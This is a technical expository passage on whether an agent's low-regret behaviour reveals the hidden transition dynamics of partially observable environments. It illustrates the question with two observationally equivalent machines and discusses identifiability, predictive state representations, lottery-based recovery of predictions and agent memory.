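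t(0.5 + u) + 0.8(1 − t) = 0.65, which gives u = 0.3(2t − 1)/(2t).

This choice of u makes all longer stretches agree as well. The proof is the same as before, except that we now convert Machine 1's probabilities (b₁, b₂) to (2tb₁, b₂ − (2t − 1)b₁).

| t, the chance that a job begins in B1 | B1 becomes B2 | B1 ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Machine 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
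| 1 (Machine 2) | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Below t = 0.5, u would have to be negative, so the range stops there. An observer who knows that the machine lies in this range learns nothing about where t lies between 0.5 and 1 by watching a perfect agent operate the machine.

Behaviour does not determine even the entries that stay constant along the range. Suppose every job begins in B1. A job in B1 stays there with chance 0.55, moves to B2 with chance 0.10 and ends with chance 0.35. A job in B2 stays there with chance 0.75, returns to B1 with chance 0.125 and ends with chance 0.125. The chances of still being busy are again 0.65, 0.445 and 0.3185, and this machine is also equivalent to the others, although jobs can now move in both directions between the two busy states.

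Counting the unknowns explains why there is so much freedom. With f(n) for the chance that the display is still busy after n further waits, all of these machines satisfy

f(n + 2) = 1.3 f(n + 1) − 0.4 f(n).

Any machine with two busy states obeys a rule of this kind, with its own two coefficients. Since f(0) is always 1, the values of f(1), f(2) and f(3) determine the coefficients and therefore the rest of the sequence. Because the display reveals the hidden state whenever it shows "idle", each job starts afresh, and the sequence f determines all observable behaviour. But the hidden dynamics have five free numbers, one for how jobs begin and two for each busy state, and these three values cannot in general determine all five.

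The example therefore doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If B1 in Machine 2 became B2 with chance 0.16 and ended with chance 0.34, the display would stay busy slightly longer. Machine 2 would then no longer match the original Machine 1, but it would match a version in which 47% of jobs are quick and 53% are slow.

### Older work on the same problem

Statisticians had already found this imbalance in processes without actions. Blackwell and Koopmans (1957), in *On the Identifiability Problem for Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, studied a process with four hidden states, in which an observer sees 0 in two of the states and 1 in the other two. They proved, also by finding a recurrence, that apart from some special cases, the probabilities of eight sequences of at most four symbols determine the probabilities of all sequences. A transition matrix for four states has twelve free numbers,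 so in general at least four of them remain undetermined, even with unlimited data.

A full account of which matrices produce the same process took much longer. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi (1992), in *Identifiability of hidden Markov information sources and their minimum degrees of freedom*, described the question as still open and announced a complete solution using linear algebra, based on a block structure in the transition matrix. The rule linking the two machines gives some idea of such blocks, since it mixes the probabilities of B1 and B2, which look alike, and leaves the probability of idle unchanged.

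The linear rule linking the two machines also follows from a general result, which *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* restates and credits to Carlyle and Paz. The result concerns a table of the probabilities of all observable sequences, with a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future. If the table's rank equals the number of hidden states, the table determines the matrices M(a, o) up to an invertible change of coordinates. Any two equivalent POMDPs that meet this condition, as both machines here do, are therefore related by an invertible linear map.

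The same paper used such a map to build its pair of equivalent POMDPs. The environment has three states in a row. The action "float" moves the agent among them, "reset" sends it to the left end, and "sense" reports whether it is at the left end without moving it. The other two states therefore look alike. The map swaps those two states and mixes 5% of one into the other. This produces a second valid POMDP whose transition probabilities, after undoing the swap, differ from the original ones by less than 0.03. An observer could tolerate such a small ambiguity. The two machines, by contrast, differ by up to 0.5 despite having the same number of hidden states, so equivalence alone does not guarantee that the remaining error is small.

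### Goal depth and test length

Nayebi observes that different hidden dynamics can lead to identical behaviour on all composite goals of bounded depth. If the environments are equivalent, behaviour is identical at any depth. Other pairs of environments agree for a while and then diverge, and for those it is important to distinguish goal depth from test length, which is the number of actions in a test.

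Suppose a program has a free trial version that locks after 30 days and a full version that never locks. The trial version's hidden state is the number of days used. No test of 30 days or fewer can distinguish the two versions. More generally, if two environments agree on all sequences up to length L, the argument about policies applies to the first L steps, so every policy has the same chance of achieving any observation goal settled by then.

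But "eventually see the lock screen" has a depth of only one, and its probability is 1 for the trial version and 0 for the full one, so an agent asked to bet on it would answer differently for the two versions. Limiting depth therefore does not keep a late difference hidden if the goals may use "eventually". If they use only "now" and "next", a goal of depth d is settled within d steps, so limiting the depth also limits the number of steps.

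### How many steps settle the question

If two models have m and n hidden states and agree on all sequences of up to m + n − 1 steps, they agree on all longer sequences too, so equivalence can be checked with a finite number of sequences. Carlyle (1967), in *Identification of State-calculable Functions of Finite Markov Chains*, treated it as known that some finite number of observations suffices for processes without actions. Paz's book gives the bound of m + n − 1 for machines with inputs.

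The proof combines the two models into one with m + n hidden states and no transitions between the two halves. For each sequence w of actions and observations, let v(w) be the column that lists the probability of w from each state. The difference between the two models' probabilities for w is the sum of the upper entries of v(w), weighted by the first model's starting probabilities, minus the sum of the lower entries, weighted by the second model's.

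Let V(k) be the span of the columns v(w) for sequences w of up to k steps. V(0) contains only multiples of the column of ones, so it has dimension 1. Adding an action a and observation o to the front of a sequence multiplies its column by M(a, o). If V(k + 1) = V(k), multiplying any column in V(k) by one of these matrices gives another column in V(k), so longer sequences add nothing new. The dimension therefore rises by at least one with each extra step until it stops rising for good. It cannot exceed m + n, so it stops rising by k = m + n − 1.

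The column for any longer sequence is thus a weighted sum of columns for sequences of up to m + n − 1 steps. If the two models agree on all these shorter sequences, the difference in each term is zero, so the models also agree on the longer sequence.

The trial version of the program needs 32 hidden states, one for each count from 0 to 30 and one for being locked, and the full version needs one. The bound is therefore 32 + 1 − 1 = 32 days. The difference appears on day 31, one day before the bound.

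For the two machines, the bound is 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 steps, but the span of the columns stops growing sooner. The table lists, for each hidden state, the chance that the display shows "busy" after every wait in a sequence of a given length. Each row is one of the columns v(w), written as a row.

| Waits, all showing "busy" | Machine 1: idle | B1 | B2 | Machine 2: idle | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
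| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.445 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.125 | 0.512 | 0.445 | 0.3185 | 0.512 |

In all six columns, the last row is 1.3 times the row for two waits minus 0.4 times the row for one wait. Sequences in which the machine returns to idle add nothing new, because it then starts afresh from a state whose entries agree. The row for every sequence is therefore a combination of the first three rows. Both machines start idle, and their idle entries agree in all three rows, which gives a second proof that they are equivalent. Their entries for B1 differ, so someone who can start the machines in B1 can tell them apart.

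A computer can run the same check on much larger models. In *Language Equivalence for Probabilistic Automata*, Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues use a slightly looser bound of m + n steps and describe methods whose running time grows polynomially with the number of states. One simple method keeps a column only if it is not a linear combination of the columns already kept, so it does not have to list every sequence.

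One test compares two versions of a program in which a ring of processes pass tokens around by tossing coins until one token is left. The versions announce each new round at different points in the loop. With 15 processes, they had 612 and 613 states and different internal structures, and the fastest method showed that they were equivalent in about four seconds. This method replaces the list of columns with random trial values, so it has a small, adjustable chance of classifying two models as equivalent when they are not.

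Kiefer and colleagues also apply equivalence to a problem where the goal is to hide the state. Students want to compute the sum of their grades without revealing any individual grade. They sit in a ring, and each pair of neighbours shares a secret random number. Each student adds the number shared on the left to their grade, subtracts the number shared on the right, and announces the remainder after division by a fixed number. The secret numbers cancel when the announcements are added. If two sets of grades with the same sum lead to equivalent models, someone who hears only the announcements cannot tell which set is real.

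All of these checks require two explicit models. An observer who knows only that the environment has at most n hidden states can still use the bound, because any two models of that size that agree for 2n − 1 steps agree forever. If the number of hidden states has no limit, no test is long enough, because the free trial could last one day longer than the test.

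## The view that hidden dynamics remain recoverable

An observer who sets goals only about observations cannot tell the two machines apart. Cifuentes shows that if the observer sets goals about hidden states instead, and an agent has low regret on them, the agent's first actions reveal the transition kernel, even in an environment where every state looks the same. The proof needs agents that may act at random, so Cifuentes deals with those first.

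### Agents that randomise

In the counting method, a deterministic agent answers with its first action. A randomising agent opens with a (for "at most k" successes) some of the time and with b (for "more than k") the rest of the time. Suppose "at most k" is the better alternative, with probability ½ + ε. An agent with a regret of at most δ must then open with a with probability at least

1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε),

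which exceeds one half once ε is larger than δ/(2(1 − δ)). The observer finds the last k at which b is at least as frequent as a, and divides it by n. Cifuentes proves that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For p = 0.3, 20 attempts and a regret of 0.1, this gives 0.21. The bound for a deterministic agent with the same regret and goal depth is 0.11.

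As the regret approaches one half, L grows without limit. An agent that tosses a fair coin on every question always gets at least half the best achievable chance of success, so a regret of one half allows answers that contain no information. A deterministic agent cannot randomise like this, so the original theorem works for any regret below 1.

Randomising still reduces accuracy when the regret limit is below one half, because choosing the worse option only some of the time adds less regret. In Nayebi's exact formula for a choice between two options, regret is the probability of choosing the worse one multiplied by the relative gap between them. With p = 0.3 and k = 6, the two options have probabilities of 0.608 and 0.392, so always choosing the worse one gives a regret of 0.355. If regret may not exceed 0.2, a deterministic agent has to open with a, but a randomising agent can open with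 b 56% of the time. An observer who goes by the more frequent action will then put the switch in the wrong place.

Cifuentes finds this loss of accuracy natural and compares it to testing whether a number is prime. The Miller–Rabin test uses random trials and well-known facts about remainders, while the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on a deeper theory of polynomials. A randomising agent can likewise perform well with less exact knowledge of its environment.

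### Goals that name hidden states

In the theorem for partially observable environments, the agent receives only observations, but its goals still refer to the true states. An attempt still means taking action a in state s, so the agent may not know when it is making one.

The original proof relies on an agent that can return to s because it observes its current state. Cifuentes instead uses a policy that makes the required opening move and then chooses every action uniformly at random. In a finite, communicating environment, this policy will eventually take a in s n times, with probability one. Each time, the environment moves to s′ with probability p, regardless of what happened before. Any particular order of r successes in n attempts therefore has probability p^r (1 − p)^(n − r), as it does under full observation.

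Because the policy does not depend on its observations, summing the probabilities of all possible observations gives a factor of one, and the observation kernel drops out of the calculation. The result is the same whether the observations are detailed, misleading or constant.

Even an agent that sees the state cannot beat these binomial probabilities, so an agent that sees less cannot either. The best achievable probabilities of "at most k" and "more than k" are therefore the same as in the fully observed case. The agent's first action still shows which is larger, and the error bound for randomising agents is unchanged.

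Cifuentes uses a small example to show why randomness helps. Two states look the same to the agent, which must take action a in one and action b in the other to reach a third state. A deterministic agent without memory takes the same action in both and never reaches the third state, while an agent that picks actions at random reaches it with probability one.

### Telling the two machines apart

We can now ask how often a job begins in B1. Pressing "wait" when the machine is idle counts as an attempt, which succeeds if the machine enters B1. The probability of success is 0.5 in Machine 1 and 1 in Machine 2. The agent bets on at most k successes in 20 attempts by pressing "wait" first, and on more than k by pressing "reset" first.

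| k | At most k, Machine 1 | At most k, Machine 2 | Best opening, Machine 1 | Best opening, Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.412 | 0 | reset | reset |
| 10 | 0.588 | 0 | wait | reset |
| 15 | 0.994 | 0 | wait | reset |
| 19 | 0.999999 | 0 | wait | reset |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | wait | wait |

An optimal agent switches at k = 10 in Machine 1 and at k = 20 in Machine 2. Dividing each k by 20 gives exactly the right values, 0.5 and 1, which no set of observation goals could achieve.

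The engineer can also use the method to find out whether jobs slow down partway through. If waiting while the job is in B1 counts as an attempt and a move to B2 counts as a success, the chance of success is 0 in Machine 1 and 0.15 in Machine 2. An optimal agent then switches at k = 0 in Machine 1 and at k = 3 in Machine 2.

This is consistent with the argument that observationally equivalent environments assign the same regret to every policy, because that argument covers only observation goals. For example, a policy that is given the question about job starts at k = 15, starts with "reset" and then presses buttons at random produces the same display histories with the same probabilities on both machines. But it achieves its goal with probability 0.006 on Machine 1 and 1 on Machine 2, because the goal depends on something the display does not show.

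Cifuentes also proves that goals with only two sequences are enough. By comparison, a goal about 20 attempts, written out in full, lists every possible order of successes and failures, which is more than a million sequences. In the simpler version, the observer asks the agent to choose between r successes in a row and m failures in a row, whose best achievable chances are p^r and (1 − p)^m. If p = 0.3, an optimal agent prefers one success to four failures, because 0.3 is more than 0.7⁴ = 0.24, but it prefers three failures to one success, because 0.3 is less than 0.7³ = 0.34. These two choices place p between 0.276 and 0.318.

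With longer runs, the error shrinks as (log n)/n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound. The agent also needs to be competent at far fewer goals, because the number of goals with only two alternatives grows singly exponentially with depth n, while the number of all possible goals grows doubly exponentially. Cifuentes states this result for deterministic agents in fully observed environments, with any regret below one half. When the state is hidden, the same sequences have the same best chances, so an optimal agent would answer the questions the same way. For the two machines, it is enough to ask whether the next two jobs will both begin in B1 or the next one will not. The chances of these outcomes are 0.25 and 0.5 in Machine 1, and 1 and 0 in Machine 2.

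### What low regret already assumes

The theorem assumes an agent that already has low regret on hidden-state goals. With the two machines, an agent cannot learn to achieve this from the display.

For the question about job starts at k = 15, let q be the probability that the agent opens with "wait". If the agent has learned only from the display, q must be the same on both machines, because everything it has seen has the same distribution on both. (If its training involves chance, q is the average over training runs.) On Machine 2 "wait" is always wrong, so the agent's regret is at least q. On Machine 1 "reset" is almost always wrong, and the regret is at least 0.994 × (1 − q). Whatever q is, the agent's regret is therefore at least 0.498 on one of the machines.

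At k = 19 the minimum regret is less than a millionth below one half, and it gets closer with more attempts. The theorem requires a regret below one half, but once the goals are deep enough, no such agent can stay within any fixed limit below one half on both machines. A deterministic agent does worse and fails almost completely on one of the machines.

The same conclusion follows from the theorem. Suppose one policy had a regret of at most δ, where δ is below one half, in two environments where the named transition has different probabilities p and q. For deep enough goals, the error bound would require the observer's estimate to be close to both p and q, which is impossible. An agent that meets the theorem's condition in one environment must therefore fail it in the other, so assuming low regret already assumes which of the two environments the agent is in.

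*Linear Partial Monitoring* deals with the same predicament as a repeated game.

In partial monitoring, a learner chooses an action each round and receives feedback that need not reveal how well it did. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) classifies a game as hopeless if the feedback cannot distinguish between competing best actions. In the worst case, the learner's total loss in such a game grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while in easy games it grows only with the square root of that number. An agent that answers the question at k = 15 a thousand times without learning the results can expect to fall about 500 successes short of the best possible score on one of the machines.

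The observer can still infer a probability from such an agent's answers. Suppose the agent considers Machine 1 60% likely and Machine 2 40% likely. Nothing on the display ever changes those odds, so the agent bets on the mixture of the two and switches at k = 12. The observer then infers a probability of 0.6, which is wrong for both machines and also differs from the agent's own average of 0.7.

### Goal feedback as an extra sensor

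Watching the display, even for a million steps, would not change the odds between Machine 1 and Machine 2, but an agent could acquire the competence if something that sees the hidden state told it whether it had succeeded. One such report is nearly enough. If the agent opens with "reset" at k = 15, completes the 20 attempts and learns that it has succeeded, this result is about 170 times more likely on Machine 2 than on Machine 1.

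The feedback therefore acts as an extra sensor. If we count it as one of the agent's observations, the two machines are no longer observationally equivalent, and an observer who received the same feedback could work out the kernel from it without studying the agent. Nayebi aptly describes the result as holding "under fully observed goals", since whatever judges success must have access to the state even though the agent does not.

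This arrangement is realistic. A program that scores a simulated robot can read the exact position of every object, including those hidden from the robot's camera. A doctor's success depends on whether the infection has gone, which a later test may show even if the symptoms did not. In such cases, a trained agent's policy can preserve information that was available only during training. An auditor who receives the robot without the simulator could still recover hidden dynamics from the robot's choices, if there is good reason to believe that it succeeds at hidden-state goals. I think this is the most useful reading of the theorem.

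The names of the states matter too. Swapping the names B1 and B2 in Machine 2 would make the goal of entering B1 from idle impossible, and an optimal agent would switch at k = 0. To do well, the agent must use the names the same way as whoever judges its success, so competence at these goals also settles which name belongs to which state, which observations leave ambiguous.

### Success without knowledge, and the cost of time

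Cifuentes calls the theorem "somewhat counterintuitive" and qualifies it in three ways. First, these goals require very little of the agent. After its opening action, it can press buttons at random, so it only needs to work out which of two events is more likely under random movement. It doesn't have to track the hidden state or find its way around.

Second, the goals refer to states that the agent may not see, so it can achieve a goal without knowing it. On Machine 2, an agent that bets on more than 15 jobs beginning in B1 will win, but the display will not show this.

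The third qualification is that the goals have no deadline, and moving at random is optimal only because delay is not penalised. The delay is modest on the two machines, where random pressing takes about 70 steps to start 20 jobs, compared with about 40 for an agent that alternates between "wait" and "reset". But suppose that reaching s takes a particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons, and that any mistake sends the agent back to the beginning. Random pressing would then take more than two million steps on average to reach s once. Cifuentes accepts that a penalty on time might make the theorem false.

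A deadline can make the counting method fail. Suppose the method is testing whether jobs in B1 move to B2 on Machine 2, with two attempts and a limit of four steps. Two failures can take as few as three steps, because a job that stays in B1 is ready for another attempt. Two successes take at least five, because the agent has to start a new job after the first. "More than one success" is therefore impossible however likely the move to B2 is, so the agent's answer carries no information about that probability. This would happen even if the agent could see the state. When the state is hidden, the agent also has to use its observations to save time, so its best chances again depend on the observation kernel, which had dropped out of the proof.

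### Back to observation goals

Cifuentes suggests using observation goals so that the agent can recognise any success, but an optimal agent then need not know the hidden dynamics. Because the two machines are equivalent, an observer cannot recover how jobs begin or whether they slow down, but could still recover that "reset" always leads to idle, since the display confirms this every time.

Goyal and Yadav's *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* assumes that the environment regularly returns to its start, so that an observer can recreate a history and question the agent again at the same point. Under this assumption, it shows that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. Instead of recreating a history exactly, the observer can accept any history that leads to nearly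 the same belief state, which adds only a small, bounded error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. However, the observer recovers the dynamics of the observations, which are the same for the two machines.

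## The view that behaviour fixes only predictions

An agent with observation goals has to know what it will observe if it acts in a certain way, but it doesn't need to know the hidden dynamics that produce those observations. An observer could therefore try to recover the agent's predictions instead of the transition kernel. The argument for this more modest aim is that an agent must track certain predictions to achieve low regret on enough observation goals, and that it needs nothing else.

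### Tests instead of hidden states

*Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposed describing an environment by the experiments that can be run on it, called tests. A test is a fixed sequence of actions together with the observations that count as success, such as "wait twice and see 'busy' both times" on one of the two machines. The predictive state is a list of the success probabilities of tests, given the history so far. It serves the same purpose as a belief state, but every entry concerns something an agent could check.

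The list is infinitely long, but a few entries determine the rest. On the two machines, let x be the chance that the display shows "busy" after the next wait, and y the chance that it shows "busy" after each of the next two. The recurrence that both machines obey gives 1.3y − 0.4x as the chance for three waits in a row, and longer stretches follow in the same way. Once the display turns idle, the machine starts afresh, so x and y settle every other test as well. If the agent waits and sees "busy", it updates both numbers by dividing by the chance of what it has just seen:

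new x = y / x,  new y = (1.3y − 0.4x) / x.

| Further steps the job has stayed busy | x | y | Chance of B1 in Machine 1 | Chance of B1 in Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.650 | 0.445 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.490 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.530 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.606 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

An agent that remembers only x and y can calculate the probability of any observation sequence, and therefore the best plan for any goal defined in terms of observations. At every step, the machines have the same x and y but different belief states, shown in the last two columns.

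Littman and colleagues illustrate the idea with a row of five hidden states. "Float" moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The display shows a 1 only if the system is already at that end when it is reset. The chance that the next reset shows a 1 is 1 just after a reset, 0.5 after one or two floats, 0.375 after three or four, and 0.3125 after five or six, and it falls towards 0.2 as the floats continue. A record of the last k steps can't always determine this chance, since all k steps may have been floats. The predictions for two tests, "reset" and "float, then reset", are always enough to determine where the system is in this sequence of chances, but an update rule that uses only these two tests is nonlinear, and a linear rule uses five.

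They also prove that if a finite POMDP can describe an environment, the linear predictive state needs no more tests than the smallest such POMDP has hidden states. Like the equivalence check for two POMDPs, their procedure keeps a test only if its probabilities of success from the hidden states are not a weighted sum of those of the tests already kept. It therefore keeps at most n tests when there are n hidden states. The two machines each have three hidden states and need three tests: the ones behind x and y, and one that always succeeds.

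In *Predictive State Representations*, which dates from 2004, Singh, James and Rudary (2012) dispense with the POMDP. They start from an infinite table of pasts and futures like the one in Carlyle and Paz's result, with tests as its columns. They insist that this table is the system itself, not a model of it. The table's rank, which they call the linear dimension, is the number of core tests that a linear predictive state needs.

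If the environment is a POMDP, the table is the product of two others. The first lists the belief state after each history, and the second lists each test's chance of success from each hidden state. Machine 1 and Machine 2 differ in both tables but have the same product, which is all we can learn from tests.

Some tables don't come from any finite set of hidden states. Singh and colleagues cite an example by Herbert Jaeger with a linear dimension of 3 that no finite POMDP can reproduce. This is possible because the update rule of a predictive state may contain negative numbers, like the −0.4 above, whereas a POMDP uses only probabilities. I think this is the best argument for treating predictions as basic. An observer could recover a finite, exact set of predictive rules for Jaeger's example, even though no finite hidden dynamics exist for it.

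Littman and colleagues go further, claiming that someone who knew the outcome of every test would know "everything there is to know about the system". This is true if "system" means the table, but an engineer who wants to know whether jobs slow down partway through uses the word to mean the process that produces the outcomes.

### Regret and the chance of a wrong bet

These results show that a predictive state is enough for acting well. Nayebi asks whether it is also necessary, and turns each test into a bet. The agent uses its report bit to predict whether the test will succeed, the environment then runs the prescribed actions, and the agent achieves its goal if the prediction was right.

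Let p be the test's chance of success and m the distance of p from one half, which Nayebi calls the margin. The better bet wins with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. If the agent makes the worse bet with probability w, the earlier formula for a choice between two options gives

δ = 2mw / (½ + m) = 4mw / (1 + 2m).

Suppose an agent bets on whether a new job will still be busy after one more wait, and the probability that it will be is 0.65. If the agent bets wrongly a fraction w of the time, its regret is 0.46w, so an agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can bet wrongly no more than 11% of the time. If the probability were 0.52, the same agent could bet wrongly up to 65% of the time. Low regret therefore requires an agent to get clear cases right but barely constrains its bets when the odds are close to even.

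Richens and colleagues need a limit on regret that holds for every goal, but Nayebi needs only a limit on regret averaged over some distribution of histories and tests. If average regret is 0.01, for example, wrong bets on tests with a margin of at least 0.1 can make up at most 3% of all bets. But if only a tenth of all bets are on such tests, up to 30% of those bets could be wrong. The distribution also has to include clear cases of both success and failure. If nearly every test succeeds, an agent that always bets on success will have low regret without predicting anything.

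### When every even-odds bet agrees

Nayebi proves that getting the clear cases right doesn't determine the predictions, no matter how many tests the observer asks about. The proof uses a pair of environments that we can picture as sealed boxes, each with buttons and a blank window. The first press of any button turns the window green or red, and it keeps that colour for ever. The colour is random but already fixed before the first press. It is green with probability 0.6 in one box and 0.9 in the other.

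Take any test with k presses. Only two observation sequences are possible, k greens or k reds, so there are four cases:

| Sequences that count as success | Chance in the first box | Chance in the second box | Best bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | success |
| All green only | 0.6 | 0.9 | success |
| All red only | 0.4 | 0.1 | failure |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | failure |

The best bet is the same for both boxes in every case, and it would be the same for any chance of green between one half and 1. After the first press, every outcome is certain and is the same for both boxes. An observer could therefore ask a perfect agent about every test after every history and never find out which box the agent has.

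Unlike the two machines, these boxes are not observationally equivalent. Someone who opened a hundred boxes of each kind would see about 60 green windows among the first kind and 90 among the second. The agent must know whether each probability is above or below one half, but even-odds bets reveal nothing more about its predictions. Better questions can therefore solve this problem.

Asking the agent to choose between two different tests doesn't help. The four possible probabilities come in the same order in both boxes, so a perfect agent would again give the same answers. The counterexample relies, however, on the colour being drawn only once. If the window could go blank and then show a newly drawn colour, "green twice in a row" would have a probability of 0.36 in one box and 0.81 in the other, and the agent's response to an even-odds bet would distinguish them. This is the counting method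 again, which needs a chance event that repeats.

### Bets against a lottery

To remedy this, Nayebi introduces an external lottery whose probability of winning, λ, is set by the observer. The agent chooses between betting on the lottery and betting that the test succeeds. By varying λ, the observer can find the value at which the agent switches its choice.

Nayebi uses K lotteries with evenly spaced probabilities (k − ½)/K, for k from 1 to K. The estimate p̂ is the fraction of these lotteries that the agent rejects in favour of the test, or its average probability of doing so if it randomises. With K = 10, the lotteries run from 0.05 to 0.95. A perfect agent rejects six of them in favour of a bet on green for the first box and nine for the second, so its estimates are exactly 0.6 and 0.9.

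For an agent with average regret δ, the mean squared error is at most

2δ + 1/(4K²).

The first term comes from the agent's losses. Suppose the agent switches at p̂ when it should switch at p. For each lottery in between, it chooses wrongly and loses |λ − p|. This loss grows linearly from zero at p to |p̂ − p| at p̂, so the total is the area of a triangle, (p̂ − p)²/2. The total can't exceed δ, so the squared error can't exceed 2δ. Randomising can't reduce the loss for a given error, because an agent that prefers the test a given share of the time loses least by preferring it to the lotteries with the lowest λ. The second term allows for the gaps between lotteries.

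| Average regret | Number of lotteries | Limit on the root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.045 |

An agent that comes within 1% of the best possible result can therefore still be off by 0.15 in a typical prediction. Using ten times as many lotteries hardly reduces this error, because mistakes near the switching point lower the agent's result so little. With a single lottery, a fair coin, the bets are again at even odds, and an agent with zero regret can still be off by 0.5.

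With 20 lotteries, a perfect agent's answers on either machine give estimates of 0.65, 0.45 and 0.30 for the probabilities that a new job stays busy for one, two and three further steps. The true probabilities are 0.65, 0.445 and 0.3185. The agent switches at the same lottery on both machines because each test has the same probability on both.

Nayebi recommends this method for agents in open-ended settings because it requires no assumptions about how the environment evolves. However, the observer has to assume that the agent's regret is low. The observer can count the agent's wins, but measuring regret also requires knowing the best possible win rate, which depends on the predictions the observer is trying to find.

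### Recovering the rules that update predictions

Lottery bets recover one prediction at a time, for one test after one history. An observer who wants the whole table needs the rules that lead from one predictive state to the next, which consist of a matrix for each combination of an action and an observation. On the two machines, the matrix for waiting and seeing "busy" takes the list (1, x, y) to (x, y, 1.3y − 0.4x), which is then divided by x.

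Nayebi shows how to recover these matrices from lottery bets. The observer needs d core tests whose predictions change by linear rules, and d histories whose predictive states are linearly independent. At each history, the observer asks about every core test, both on its own and with one extra action and observation at the front. For the two machines, this means 15 tests at each of three histories. If S is the matrix of core predictions and Y is the matrix of extended predictions for a given action and observation, the rule for that action and observation is Y S⁻¹.

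The difficulty lies in the inverse. If the chosen histories lead to similar predictions, small errors in S become large errors in S⁻¹, so the theorem's guarantee holds only when

d √[(1 + number of actions × number of observations) × (2δ + 1/(4K²))] ≤ 1 / (2‖S⁻¹‖),

where ‖S⁻¹‖ measures how much the inverse can magnify an error. For the two machines, we can take the starting position, a job that has just begun and a job that has stayed busy for twenty further steps. The magnification is then about 13. Even with no regret at all, the observer needs 90 lotteries per test, or 4,050 questions. With any number of lotteries, the agent's average regret must stay below about 0.000016. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so the method may well work for less perfect agents, but the theorem promises nothing about them. Nayebi suggests that its assumptions can hold in restricted deployments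 where the task is finite and can start again.

The recovered rules do give some information about what is behind the display. The numbers 1.3 and −0.4 imply that the chance of staying busy is a mixture of two decaying terms, with rates of 0.5 and 0.8 per step, which are the solutions of z² = 1.3z − 0.4. In Machine 1, 0.5 is the chance that a quick job continues at each step, and 0.8 is the chance that a slow job does. But in the equivalent machine whose jobs move in both directions, B1 stays as it is with chance 0.55 and B2 with chance 0.75, so neither rate is the chance of staying in a particular state. Many different hidden dynamics can produce the two rates that behaviour fixes.

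### What an agent has to remember

The methods above recover an agent's predictions from its answers to questions about them. Another theorem by Nayebi concerns what the agent must keep in memory between observations. Memory here means any summary of the history that the agent's bets depend on, such as a counter, a belief state or the activity of a neural network.

Suppose that two histories end with the same observation, and that some test has a chance of at least ½ + γ after one of them and at most ½ − γ after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it bets on success with the same probability q in both. Its chance of betting wrongly is 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, which averages one half whatever q is. By the formula for regret, its average regret over the two histories is at least

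½ × 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

On either machine, an agent sees "busy" whether a job has just begun or has been running for a long time. The chance that the job stays busy for two further steps is 0.445 in the first case and 0.64 in the second. With γ = 0.055, an agent that remembers only the current display must have an average regret of at least 0.099 when betting on this outcome. To do better on either machine, it has to keep some record of the job's age. An agent therefore has to distinguish between histories to achieve low regret, but it doesn't need any beliefs about hidden states.

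An agent may remember more than it needs, so Nayebi adds a minimality condition, under which the agent makes only the distinctions that its confident bets require. The memory states of two agents match one to one if both agents meet this condition, their regret approaches zero, and the questions expose every such distinction. Nayebi connects this result with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that AI models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. On the two machines, minimal agents would come to share a set of predictions. An agent trained on Machine 1 and one trained on Machine 2 could exchange memories without either performing worse.

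Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for ordinary goals instead of bets. Their agent sees the state but not which of several domains it is in, and the domain affects what its actions do. They assume that all good policies in two domains pass through the same state, and that no action is worth taking there in both domains. An agent that is close to optimal in both domains must then have different memories in that state depending on the domain. For example, suppose the agent is sure to reach the state, the right action is worth 0.5 more than the wrong one, and the agent falls at most 0.05 short of the best value in each domain. Ignoring discounting, the two distributions of memory states must differ by at least 0.8 in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of memory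 states.

They test this in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm, and in half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. An agent without memory can succeed at most half the time. The results, averaged over eight training runs, were as follows:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 |
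| Last three steps | 0.88 |
| Recurrent network, states only | 0.75 |
| Recurrent network, states and actions | 0.78 |
| No memory, but given the domain | 1.00 |

Yamin and colleagues then tried to identify the domain by applying a classifier to the agents' internal activity at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier did no better than chance. On later visits, after the agent had entered an arm and come back, it was right 97% to 100% of the time for the three agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without.

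The experiment illustrates the theorem more than it tests it. Yamin and colleagues define near-optimality by comparison with the best policy for each domain, which turns the correct way immediately. When an agent first reaches the fork, its observations don't reveal which way is correct, so no agent can come close enough to that standard in both domains for the theorem to apply. The theorem also doesn't explain why the agent without memory did so much worse than 50%. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals, which often kept it from settling on a direction at the fork.

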